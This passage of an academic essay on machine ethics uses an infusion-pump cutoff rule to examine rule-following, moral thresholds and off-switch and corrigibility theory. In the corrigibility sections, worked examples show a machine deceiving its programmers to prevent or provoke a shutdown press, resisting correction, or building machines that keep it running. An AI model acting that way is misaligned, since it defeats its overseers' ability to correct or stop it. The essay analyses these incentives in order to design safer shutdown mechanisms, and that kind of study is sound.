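Suppose that the check reads a one-byte copy of the requested rate. A byte can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a request for 260 wraps round and reads as 4. The check passes it, and the motor runs at its maximum of 100 mg an hour. Anyone would call this a fault, but an engineer could say that the chip had perfectly followed a different rule, "stop above 10, except from 256 to 266". The circuits behave identically on both descriptions, so we can't tell from the machine's workings alone whether it has malfunctioned. That depends on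 what its designers meant it to do, a point Saul Kripke made about calculating machines in 1982.

Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, similarly distinguish behaviour that a rule governs from behaviour that follows a rule. A falling rock obeys the law of gravity and cannot make a mistake, but a diner working out a tip can, and other people can correct her. Seo and Thorson hold that following a rule requires a community whose members can correct one another. On their account, the pump is closer to the rock, and the rule belongs to the people who call its behaviour a fault.

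People share this weakness with machines, as Wittgenstein's pupil shows. Most pupils do write 1002, even without a final rule for applying rules, because they share training, reactions and a way of life with their teacher. Badea and Artus accept this, and propose that developers should show machines how to behave as well as telling them.

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan thinks developers have three options, each with a serious drawback. They can fix the meaning of a moral principle strictly, which produces mechanical decisions like the one that leaves a patient in pain. They can let the machine interpret an instruction such as "stop if the infusion does more harm than good", and risk a reading that nobody would accept. Or they can train it on what people do, but then a pump trained on a ward where nurses habitually undertreat pain will undertreat it too.

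Arvan believes that people cope by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating meanings, and that a machine with more processing power could eventually do this better. This approach may suit a machine that advises on hospital policy, but it seems less promising for a shutdown mechanism, because there is no time to negotiate while a patient is receiving ten times the right dose.

### Derived meaning

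It is also doubtful whether the rule is about patients at all. The "r" in "r > 10" stands for a rate in milligrams an hour because the programmers decided that it would. The same instructions could stop a lift when more than ten people step in. Philosophers call such meaning derived. Ink on a page means something because people read it, whereas a person's thought that she is in pain seems to mean what it does without a reader. John Searle argued that computer programs have only derived meaning. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions for matching symbols, without understanding the questions or his answers.

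If Searle is right, a more elaborate rule wouldn't help. The designers could add a variable called "suffering" and weigh it against "risk", but the names would be notes to other programmers, like the comment. The pump would behave the same if they renamed the variables "a" and "b".

A flow sensor's reading rises and falls with the actual flow, and would do so even if everybody left the hospital. So the reading carries information about the drug in roughly the way that smoke carries information about fire. This gives the pump some meaning of its own, but only about flow, because nothing in the pump varies with whether a death would be bad.

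Daniel Dennett rejected the contrast between derived and original meaning. He thought that human thoughts get their meaning from the purposes for which natural selection designed brains, so human meaning is derived too. On his view, the difference between a nurse and a pump is one of degree, though very large. *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, by Pock, Ye and Moore, likewise offers a theory of meaning that extends beyond humans, and it takes large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) to be "meaning-agents". On either theory, the pump rule has very little of what meaning requires.

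### Does the machine need to understand?

Moor points out that a chess program plays well without any awareness of playing, so perhaps skill at ethics doesn't need awareness either. Semler argues similarly that a being without conscious experience could in principle have each of the capacities that moral agency requires, including moral understanding. This seems right about Hills's six abilities, none of which obviously requires conscious experience. The pump rule's lack of awareness is therefore not its main problem.

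Moor's comparison supports the case for fixed rules less than the case for more capable machines. A chess program deals with positions that nobody has seen before, while the pump deals only with rates. Chess also has an agreed test of success, so when a program plays a strange move and wins, people conclude that the move was good. There is no such test for a strange stop by a pump, so people have to consider the reasons for it themselves.

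Some machine ethicists ask only that machines behave well. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson describe an ethical machine as one that makes and acts on ethical decisions but lacks the qualities that make humans responsible for theirs. They consider this an advantage because they don't want machines that can act unethically, and they want the blame to fall on the people who design and build them. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which also doesn't mention acting because of them.

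Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think motives matter in killing. They imagine a racist who joins a just war for the chance to kill people of an ethnic group he hates, but kills only legitimate targets. Something is wrong with sending him even though his behaviour is correct. An autonomous weapon has no hatred, but it doesn't act for the right reasons either, and they see this as an objection to using it.

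Semler (2025) develops a broader version in *On Artificial Moral Agency*. When someone hands a high-stakes moral decision to a machine that is not a moral agent, what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. Semler thinks this wrongs people even if the machine is accurate.

Applied to stops, the objection has force in some cases and hardly any in others. A patient whom the pump saves from an overdose has little reason to complain that it didn't care about him. But one left in pain by a rule that nobody can override can more reasonably complain that no one considered his case. The designers could address that complaint, without giving the pump any moral understanding, by letting someone at the bedside consider his case and override the rule.

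People can't codify their morals either, yet they still act well. McDowell would agree, since his example is a decent person whose judgement goes beyond her rules. But this reply helps only agents that have something besides rules to go on. A nurse who can't say exactly when 14 mg is acceptable can still look at the patient, while the pump has only the number. Semler makes a related point about the complaint that critics hold machines to a standard that people fail to meet. People often fail to use their capacity to reason well about morals, but that is different from lacking the capacity.

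### A stop that a language model decides

Suppose the designers replace the rule with a language model that reads the chart, decides whether to stop the pump, and writes down why. It might flag a weight of 700 kilograms, let the dying patient have his 14 mg, and detect the dangerous second drug. The codifiability argument no longer applies in its original form, because its first step is false. A language model runs on code, but that code specifies how to multiply and add numbers, and nobody wrote rules about patients into it.

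A model that can write explanations also does much better on Hills's list than the pump did. Philosophers disagree about what explains this performance. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that some credit these systems with human-like capacities, while others see shallow pattern matching. They trace the dispute to older disagreements about language and thought.

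Semler's thesis is sceptical. She grants that models often appear to have all six abilities, but thinks this appearance breaks down, especially when they have to handle similar but different cases. She cites an experiment by Wang, Yue and Sun in which models gave correct answers and then often abandoned them when a user pushed back with invalid criticism. On a ward, a confident nurse could talk such a model out of a correct stop. However, Semler's evidence comes from models of 2022 to 2024, so it is a weak guide to those of 2026.

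Better scores alone would not refute more recent sceptics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that good outputs in moral scenarios do not show the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind them. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate models' ethical competence and found that most check whether a model matches human judgements. A model could pass such a test by predicting what people say.

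Stated reasons may not settle the matter either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined the moral explanations of 13 models and found that some gave justifications that ranked much higher on a scale of moral development than the choices they were defending. This matters for shutdown mechanisms because an inspector who reads "stopped because of a drug interaction" in the log will want to know whether the interaction caused the stop. With the pump rule, she can check the cause by reading one line.

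Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the sceptics have overstated their empirical case. They asked models to list the points a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, as philosophers had done, and the frontier models' lists captured 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. Being able to say what matters in an unfamiliar case is a large part of what Hills requires, but not all of it. Zhu and Lazar also leave open how performance relates to genuine competence.

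The argument against coded rules therefore doesn't apply to a language model, and whether such a model understands remains unsettled. Even if it does, "inherit" may be the wrong word. The model would have learned why overdoses are bad from text written by millions of strangers and from later training by its developers, before anyone on the pump project wrote any code. The pump's designers might share its reasons without having supplied them.

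### What there is to inherit

How much of this matters depends on what moral judgements are. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks about them. If they are right, a machine has more to grasp than its designers' opinions, and it could copy those opinions faithfully and still be wrong. Suppose the designers sincerely believed that dying patients ought to bear their pain. Stopping the pump at 14 mg an hour would then match their judgement but would still be wrong. A realist should want a fail-safe to track the moral truth, and should treat its agreement with the designers as evidence that it does so only to the extent that they are good judges.

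Expressivists hold that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude such as disapproval rather than describing a fact. On this view, a fail-safe would have to inherit its designers' attitudes. A line of code could record its designers' disapproval of overdoses without having any attitude itself, just as a signed petition can. But some expressivists describe the relevant attitudes in terms of what they do. Allan Gibbard, for example, treats moral judgements as something like plans. A machine that formed plans, revised them and kept them consistent might come closer to having such attitudes than a fixed threshold, which does none of these things.

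Relativists think that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or some other framework. On this view, a pump designed in one country would inherit that country's standards about pain and risk, and a stop that was correct by those standards could be a mistake in a hospital abroad. Seo and Thorson's worry is most serious here. If following a rule depends on a community that can correct mistakes, and people disagree about which community has authority over an ethical rule, then nobody can say whether the machine has followed it. Language models have a distinctive version of this problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that they can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives but have no stable standpoint of their own, so they have access to many frameworks without having inherited any particular one.

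Even if there were no moral knowledge for a fail-safe to inherit, the problem would remain. Hills's reply to a similar thought about advice applies here: a person who really believed that no moral judgement was true or better justified than another ought to stop making them, and hardly anybody does. The pump's designers would still care whether patients die. In practice, doubt about moral truth tends to make people more cautious about what they delegate. Adam Poulsen, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, would let machines make ethical decisions only within limited situations that people set in advance, because he thinks there are no absolute moral truths to rely on. The Andersons would keep people involved wherever the ethics is in dispute.

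### Moral change and fixed code

People also change their minds about right and wrong. A nurse who has kept doses low for twenty years may watch one patient die in pain and come to think she owes patients something different. In the same case, the pump only records another stop, and its rule does not change.

Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, argues that this kind of change depends on habit. Habits are physical as well as mental, so breaking them takes effort and can hurt. They also give people a picture of the world that is firm enough for an event to upset. She thinks computers have nothing comparable, so an unexpected input can make them update without the kind of surprise that leads people to question how they live. She fears that if machines revised their own morals, they would do it so differently from humans that people could no longer understand the results.

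Fixed code has the opposite problem, since it reflects its designers' moral views as they were on the day they finished it. This can be a strength, because people change for the worse too, and a limit that nobody can loosen on a busy night will protect some patients. But the limit stays the same whether people's judgment has lapsed or improved. If the hospital comes to believe that its old attitude to pain was cruel, the limit of 10 will go on enforcing that attitude until somebody edits it.

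Delacroix recommends that decision-support systems regularly jolt their users out of moral complacency. A pump could do a little of this by asking the nurse for her reason whenever she exceeds a soft limit and sending her answers to the people who set the limit. A hospital could also give each limit an expiry date, so that someone has to reconsider the reasons for it. The designers would still have to decide what the pump should do if the date passed without a review, and stopping every infusion would be a poor choice.

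## What mathematical models of stopping rules and off-switches show

Stopping every infusion whose limit has expired would be a poor choice because a needless stop also does harm. Simple mathematics helps in judging how much of that harm is worth risking to prevent an overdose, which depends partly on how likely an overdose is.

### A threshold is a moral weighting

Suppose that a false stop costs C and a missed stop costs H, measured on one scale of badness, and that correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of harm is p, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the stop is needless with probability 1 − p. Carrying on has an expected cost of pH. Stopping is therefore better when pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

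p > C/(C + H)

If a missed stop is 99 times as bad as a false one, the pump should stop whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1%. If it is only 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Engineers can estimate the probability of harm from records, but not how much worse a missed stop is than a false one. For that, somebody has to judge how many hours of untreated pain are as bad as one death.

Suppose an alarm stops an infusion pump when it detects an overdose, and patients are getting an overdose in 100 of 1,000,000 infusion hours. If the alarm catches 99% of these and goes off wrongly in 0.5% of the other 999,900, it stops the pump correctly 99 times and by mistake about 5,000 times. Only about 1.9% of its stops are right, because overdoses are so rare.

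Whether the hospital should let this alarm stop the pump depends on the ratio of H to C. If H is 99 times C, stopping makes sense because 1.9% is above the 1% threshold. The alarm then reduces the total harm from 9,900C, for 100 overdoses, to about 5,100C, for the false stops and the one missed overdose. If H is only 9 times C, 1.9% is far below the 10% threshold, and the alarm raises the total harm from 900C to about 5,000C. In that case, the engineers would have to cut the rate of wrong alarms from 0.5% to below 0.09% before the alarm did more good than harm.

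The calculation also works backwards, from a threshold to the moral weighting it implies. A hospital that connects this alarm accepts about 5,000 false stops to prevent 99 overdoses, so it is treating an overdose as at least 50 times as bad as a needless stop. A threshold commits the people who use it to such a weighting even if none of them has considered it, as may be the case here if the setting came from the factory.

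One threshold also has to serve patients whom a needless stop would harm to different degrees. If a needless stop is three times as bad for a dying patient, the ratio of 99 falls to 33 and the threshold rises to about 2.9%, so the same alarm should no longer stop his pump. On a ward where overdoses are ten times as common, about 17% of stops would be right, and even the hospital with the ratio of 9 should connect the alarm. An engineer can't tell whether the alarm stops the pump too often by examining the alarm alone, because that also depends on how common overdoses are and how much harm a needless stop does.

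Every infusion carries some risk of death, so a designer who says that no amount of pain could ever outweigh a death has in effect set the threshold at zero, and the pump would never run. This is a difficulty for people who object to putting pain and death on one scale at all.

### The off-switch game

The pump can't change or bypass its threshold. A more capable machine might be able to prevent people from stopping it, and almost any goal would give it a reason to, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In this literature, words like "prefer" and "believe" are shorthand for how a machine chooses and don't imply that it has a mind.

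In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when such a machine would leave its off-switch alone. Their robot aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer by telling her its plan and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

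Say the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to her and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average. If she always knows which case she is in, deferring is worth 6, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one. If she errs with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off as long as she errs less than about 43% of the time.

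A more confident robot might expect a 0.9 chance of +10 and a 0.1 chance of −20. Acting is then worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e, where e is the human's error rate, so the robot should defer only if she errs less than about 18% of the time. If she errs a quarter of the time, this robot should act on its own, even though the unsure robot should still defer.

Both limits come from one formula. Let G be the expected gain from the good case and L the expected loss from the bad case (6 and 8 in the first example, 9 and 2 in the second). Deferring is the best choice when e is below min(G, L) / (G + L). So a robot that expects almost no loss will defer only to a human who rarely errs.

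Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never gains by disabling its off-switch when the person overseeing it is perfectly rational. If the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad, it does strictly better by deferring to that person. They also prove that a robot that is certain what the person wants should defer only if the person never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result in a different model. When such a robot defers to a fallible person, its expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from acting and from stopping, which can't exceed the better of the two.

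### The judgement is in the person

If a coin toss controls the switch instead of the person, e is 0.5, and deferring is worth −1 in the first example and 3.5 in the second, half the value of acting in each. The robot should now switch itself off in the first case and act in the second. The switch works as well as before, but deferring is no longer the best choice because its benefit came entirely from the person's tendency to press the switch when the action is bad.

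Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random stop to a lightning strike, from which the robot learns nothing about what people want. They also think it would be irresponsible to give an off-switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

The robot can therefore defer well without moral understanding, as long as it has a fair estimate of how often the person is right. The game doesn't require the person to have moral understanding either, since deferring to a printed table that was right equally often would be worth just as much. The model represents her judgement only by the number e, and doesn't specify what makes e small.

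The robot in the game also serves only one person, and the +10 and −20 are what the action is worth to her. If she is a nurse and the action is to keep an infusion running, the patient's welfare affects those values only as much as she cares about him. Stopping the infusion to spare her some trouble would count as a correct decision if she preferred it, even if it left the patient in pain.

A constant error rate is a simplification. In the fuller version, she allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. With β = 10 she wrongly blocks the +10 action about 27% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 one only about 12% of the time, and deferring is worth about 3.4 in the first example. This assumes that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, which is generous to anyone who has worked a night shift. If the robot's belief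 about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × R

Here S is the average rate at which her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and R is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if her interventions were random, and the first is its expected gain from their depending on the action's value. If S is negative, so that she tends to block better actions more often, deferring is never best.

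*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic and drops them. It shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality.

Designers shouldn't simply make the robot as unsure as possible about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that is too unsure is useless, and that uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that a robot that knows exactly what the person wants might still need an off-switch, because the person might know something about the situation that the robot doesn't. But in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where each side can have private information, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less.

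### When deference is not guaranteed

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that the guarantee rests on three strong assumptions: that the machine maximises expected utility, that it is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly, and that it has perfect access to the person's preferences.

He attacks the last of these with an assistant called Rob, who can book Alice an expensive hotel or ask her first. Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 90% chance that she says yes, and in those cases the hotel is worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. If there is a probability ε that her answer misleads Rob, because the line is bad or because she is lying to him or to herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε passes about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

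The 1.2% is small because little can go wrong in the example, where G is 40.5 and L is only 0.5. Another action might have a 0.999 chance of +10 and a 0.001 chance of −1,000. The machine is far surer of this action than Rob is of the hotel, yet it should defer to anybody who errs less than about 9% of the time, because the rare loss is so large. Large possible losses favour deference, provided the machine gives them a realistic probability.

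Neth replies that whether Rob is right not to defer depends on Rob's starting beliefs. He borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky permanently orange. If Rob is confident enough that people won't mind, Rob goes ahead without asking. The game was meant to show that designers need not write down exactly what people want, because the machine will always check. If the machine checks only when its starting beliefs are sensible, designers have to specify sensible beliefs instead, which Neth presumes is just as hard. This seems to me the most serious objection to the game.

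The result also surprises people who know I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a rational agent expect to do worse. Neth explains that deferring to Alice not only gives Rob information but also commits Rob to doing what she says. If ε is 2%, Rob loses nothing by listening to her, but only because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says.

Good's theorem has assumptions too. A machine that gives special weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid evidence because it can mislead, yet designers may well want this kind of caution. The theorem also assumes the machine is certain that it will update its probabilities by the standard rule. Computing that rule exactly can take impractically long, so a sensible machine would have some doubt, and Neth says that any doubt at all leads to some situation in which the machine should refuse free information.

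These counterexamples show that the proof of deference can fail, but a machine may still defer nearly always. Neth thinks the risk is substantial in practice because people often send misleading signals about what they want. But he admits that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, which makes both the proof and his counterexamples less relevant to those models.

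Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programmers' mistakes can also remove the incentive to obey. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns a person's goals from her actions. Suppose the designers of the first robot accidentally score the bad outcome as +5 instead of −20. The robot then expects to do good either way, so it can only interpret a press of the switch as a human error. It therefore has no incentive to obey the off-switch, even though the switch is there to deal with designers' mistakes.

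### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already required more of a machine than tolerating its off-switch. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. At a minimum, it lets them alter it or turn it off and does not deceive or manipulate them. It also tends to repair its safety measures when they break, or at least reports the damage, and it ensures that any new system it builds is corrigible too.

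They doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough. Their example is a machine that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a press of the switch is evidence about the goal itself. That helps only if the designers have correctly specified what a press means, so Carey's problem arises again.

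For the shutdown button alone, they set out five requirements:

1. The machine shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other machines only if those obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious design gives the machine its normal score if nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that a machine that maximises its expected score then has a reason to prevent the press if the reward is too small, and to cause it if the reward is too large.

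An example with invented numbers shows why. A machine expects to score 100 if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. It can change that chance to 10% or 90% by deceiving them, but the effort lowers its score for running to 90. If the reward for shutting down is 0, not interfering is worth 50 and preventing the press is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. If the reward is 300, not interfering is worth 200 and causing the press is worth 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 300 = 279, so the machine might deliberately do something harmful to make them press the button. If the reward is 100, not interfering is worth 100, preventing the press is worth 91 and causing it is worth 99, so the machine does best by not interfering.

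The balanced reward works here because interfering with the button lowers the machine's score. If it didn't, the machine would score 100 whatever it did, and it would have no reason in its goals to leave the button alone. Designers would also need to get the balance right in situations they hadn't foreseen.

Soares and colleagues argue that if a machine has a reason to mislead people, penalising deception would lead it to look for ways of misleading them that its code doesn't define as deception. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would prefer a system that in some sense understands that it might be flawed, but concede that nobody was close to formalising such understanding. A good nurse who asks a colleague to check her sums has this understanding, but neither uncertainty about a score nor a balanced reward seems to amount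 to it.

They also assume that the programmers can already specify what a safe shutdown is, which they call unrealistic. For the dying patient on the pump, for example, "off" means no painkiller.

### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues studied machines that maximise expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how much of the trouble remains under weaker assumptions. He wants a machine that shuts down when somebody presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and is otherwise good at its job.

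His first theorem connects what a machine prefers to what it does. A machine that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers shutdown will try to cause it. In the setting he uses, tampering changes only the chance of a press and costs nothing else. The theorem assumes that the machine:

- ranks two options in the same way whatever other options it has
- thinks at least one step ahead
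- doesn't mind tampering with the button as such
- doesn't mind how probability is divided between outcomes it ranks as equal
- has transitive preferences, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C
- prefers a better chance of whatever it prefers

A machine with no preference about the button would avoid this, but the second theorem suggests that few useful machines are like that. It keeps the assumptions about other options and transitivity and adds completeness, which means that for any two options, the machine either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

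Thornley's example is a machine that discovers facts. It may have a short or long run before shutdown and discover from 0 to 5 facts in either, so there are 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it ranks 3 facts in a short run as equal to 2 in a long one, it must therefore prefer 4 facts in a short run to 2 in a long one. By the same reasoning, each short run can tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs are ties. In the other 30, the machine prefers one run to the other, and so it often has a preference about whether somebody presses the button.

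The third theorem accounts for the effort that tampering takes. It keeps completeness, transitivity and the assumption about other options. It also assumes that the machine's success at each step can be measured by a number, and that the machine ranks two histories as equal if their numbers and shutdown times are the same. The more patient such a machine is, the more it will give up now to control the button later. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 at this one, and that a step with no discoveries is worth no more to it than having already shut down. Then it would give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown and find the 101. Designers could make it less patient, but a machine that cares only about the next moment can't do much.

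Developers might train the machine to dislike tampering, which would break the assumption that it doesn't mind tampering. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. Developers can reward a machine for not blocking the button, but it might still mislead people, get another machine to block the button, or build a decoy. They would struggle to tell whether it had learned a general aversion or a list of particular ones. Even a general aversion might be too weak when the machine has an unusually good opportunity.

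Thornley thinks giving up completeness is worth exploring. Many people can't rank a career in law against one in music, and a slightly higher salary for the lawyer doesn't settle it, though it would if they had valued the two careers equally. A machine with similar gaps in its preferences between short and long runs could care a lot about doing its job in either and still not prefer one to the other. In a quick review of the conditions, he finds none that, if dropped, would clearly leave a machine both useful and safe to switch off.

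The theorems apply only to machines that can affect whether people stop them. Thornley contrasts these with MuZero, a game-playing program that can't affect its own shutdown, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. The same is true of the pump rule, because it has no goals.

### A machine that aims at its own shutdown

The off-switch game relies on a person who judges well. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that people may struggle to assess a powerful system and may be tempted to keep it running because it is so useful. He proposes making shutdown the system's primary goal, an idea he calls unorthodox. Useful work would be a secondary goal, which the system would pursue only if it couldn't get itself shut down. A weak system would therefore do its work, while a dangerously capable one would get itself shut down. The system's own ability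 would trigger the shutdown, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) earlier proposed systems whose only final goal is their own shutdown. They discuss the worry that such a system would manipulate people into pressing the button, as in Soares and colleagues' case of the oversized reward, and argue that designers can overcome this problem.

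Conitzer's own worries are mostly about how to specify the goal. A system whose only goal is to be off could achieve it by blowing up the world. It might first create other AI systems to keep it off, or delay its shutdown while it rearranges the world to make its plan more likely to succeed. Designers could ask it to stop quickly and gracefully, with little effect on anything else, but then they would have to define "gracefully".

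Even "shutdown" is ambiguous. A system whose goal is to press the shutdown button might find a way to press it without turning off, then gather resources to press it again to make sure it had succeeded. If the goal is to be off, the system might ignore the button and shut itself down in a more destructive way. Conitzer suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down. Other instructions can still interfere. For example, a system trained to complete every task it is given might postpone shutdown until it had finished a secondary task.

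The designers would stop a dangerous system because it might hurt people. This system would stop because stopping is its goal, so it might stop exactly when they would want it to without sharing their reason. Most of the problems Conitzer describes come from this difference. Anyone who wanted the system off in order to protect people would already understand that blowing up the world is not an acceptable way to do it.

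### What no program can check

No checking program can reliably prove that an arbitrary program will never do harm, so designers cannot count on having such a proof to avoid these problems before they switch a system on. The reason goes back to the halting problem, the problem of deciding, from any program and its input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever.

Suppose a program called Halts could always correctly predict whether a given program would finish on a given input. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes any program's code and uses Halts to check whether that program would finish if given its own code as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever, and if it is no, Contrary finishes. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what Halts predicts. Halts is wrong in either case, so no such program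 can exist.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), by Alfonseca and colleagues, applies this to harm, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) sets out the proof. Suppose a program called Harm could tell whether any given program would hurt people. For any program T that only calculates, we could write a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, sets a pump to a lethal rate. The new program hurts somebody exactly when T finishes, so Harm could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

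Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is more general. It applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what programs compute rather than how their code is written. No program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property. The pump designers' crude limit, "never outputs a rate above 10", is such a property, so the theorem does not depend on morality being subtle.

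*On Controllability of AI* notes that the proof about harm covers only arbitrary programs. A particular program may be easy to prove safe. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' robot floor cleaner is safe near the stairs if engineers can list and check everything that may happen. A controller with 20 bits of memory and no other storage has about a million possible states, and a computer can check them all. As memory grows, the method still works in principle but soon takes too long.

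A checker can also be useful without being right every time. It could approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including many harmless ones. This avoids missed stops but causes false ones, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile again depends on C and H. When the AI system requests a rate, the pump rule compares that number with 10, which takes one step whatever program produced the request. Because the rule doesn't predict anything, the computability results don't rule it out, but they also don't show that 10 is the right number.

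In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues more boldly that, because of the halting problem, nobody can guarantee that a machine that infers moral principles from data will always reach an answer, as a moral agent must. The machine he considers checks whether an action has some moral property and is consistent with all the machine's earlier moral commitments. His example is a military drone that might never decide between two actions.

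This argument moves too quickly from a limit on programs in general to a claim about each one. No method settles every case, but a given drone's program can still be certain to finish, as it is when it only checks an action against a short list of simple commitments. People can't guarantee that they will always make up their minds either. Designers can also give a machine a deadline, after which it does something they chose in advance. A drone could hold fire, for example, but the pump's designers would still have to choose between letting the drug run and cutting it off.

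## Experiments with robots and language models given moral rules

A machine that may run out of time needs a default, and an experiment at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory shows what can happen without one. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a rule for keeping others out of danger. The rule worked every time one other robot needed help. When two needed help, the robot often went back and forth between them until it was too late to save either.

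### A rescue robot with one rule

The danger was a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, in a small arena. A second robot, standing in for a person, couldn't detect the hole and drove straight at it. Twice a second, a laptop linked to the rescuer simulated about 30 possible next moves, up to ten seconds ahead, and estimated how dangerous each would be for both robots.

The researchers explain the rule with a simplified example in which danger runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still or turns left, the person falls into the hole, so the robot scores 0 and the person scores 10. If it drives straight on, both fall in. If it turns right, it bumps into the person before she reaches the hole, which scores 4 for each of them. Under the rule, the robot makes the move that is least dangerous for the person. If she is equally safe whatever it does, it makes a move that is safe for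 itself. In this example the robot turns right and scores 4, although it could have scored 0 by standing still or turning left.

When the rescuer had one stand-in to protect, it cut across the stand-in's path in every run, and the stand-in's ordinary collision avoidance steered it away from the hole. The researchers then added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, according to Winfield's blog post about the experiment (2014).

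The rescuer had time to save one stand-in. But the program recalculated everything every half-second and kept no record of its last choice, so the rescuer would set off towards one stand-in, turn towards the other, and arrive too late for both. Many of the successes were luck, because the robots never started in exactly the same place or at the same moment, and so the program sometimes detected danger to one stand-in slightly earlier.

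The rescuer always followed its rule, but the rule didn't include the idea that saving one is better than saving neither, or that a rescuer should stick to its choice. A lifeguard with two swimmers in trouble knows these things without being told. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a way to break ties because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a reasonable concern about whom to save, but a coin toss would have been fair to both stand-ins, and a robot that stuck to the result would probably have saved one of them in most of the 14 failures.

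The experiment is mainly relevant to whether a machine agrees with its designers' judgement. Nobody in the laboratory wanted both stand-ins to reach the hole, so the 14 failures count against agreement. There is better evidence that the robot carried its designers' values, since they built it to protect others and it often did. Winfield, Michael and colleagues acknowledge in *Machine Ethics* that robots have no intentions, but they call an ethical robot "an instantiation" of its designers' good intentions. Nobody claimed that the robot understood why falling into a hole is bad. Winfield told Elektor magazine that people can choose whether to behave ethically, whereas his robots are hard-wired.

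Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield later built a model of the robot's decision program and checked it mathematically. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), they report that the model selects actions that keep people out of harm's way when it can. Their method requires someone to set the ethical priorities beforehand, and it ranks individuals first and outcomes second. Ranking one stand-in above the other would presumably have ended the hesitation, but someone would have had to explain why that one mattered more.

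### One changed line

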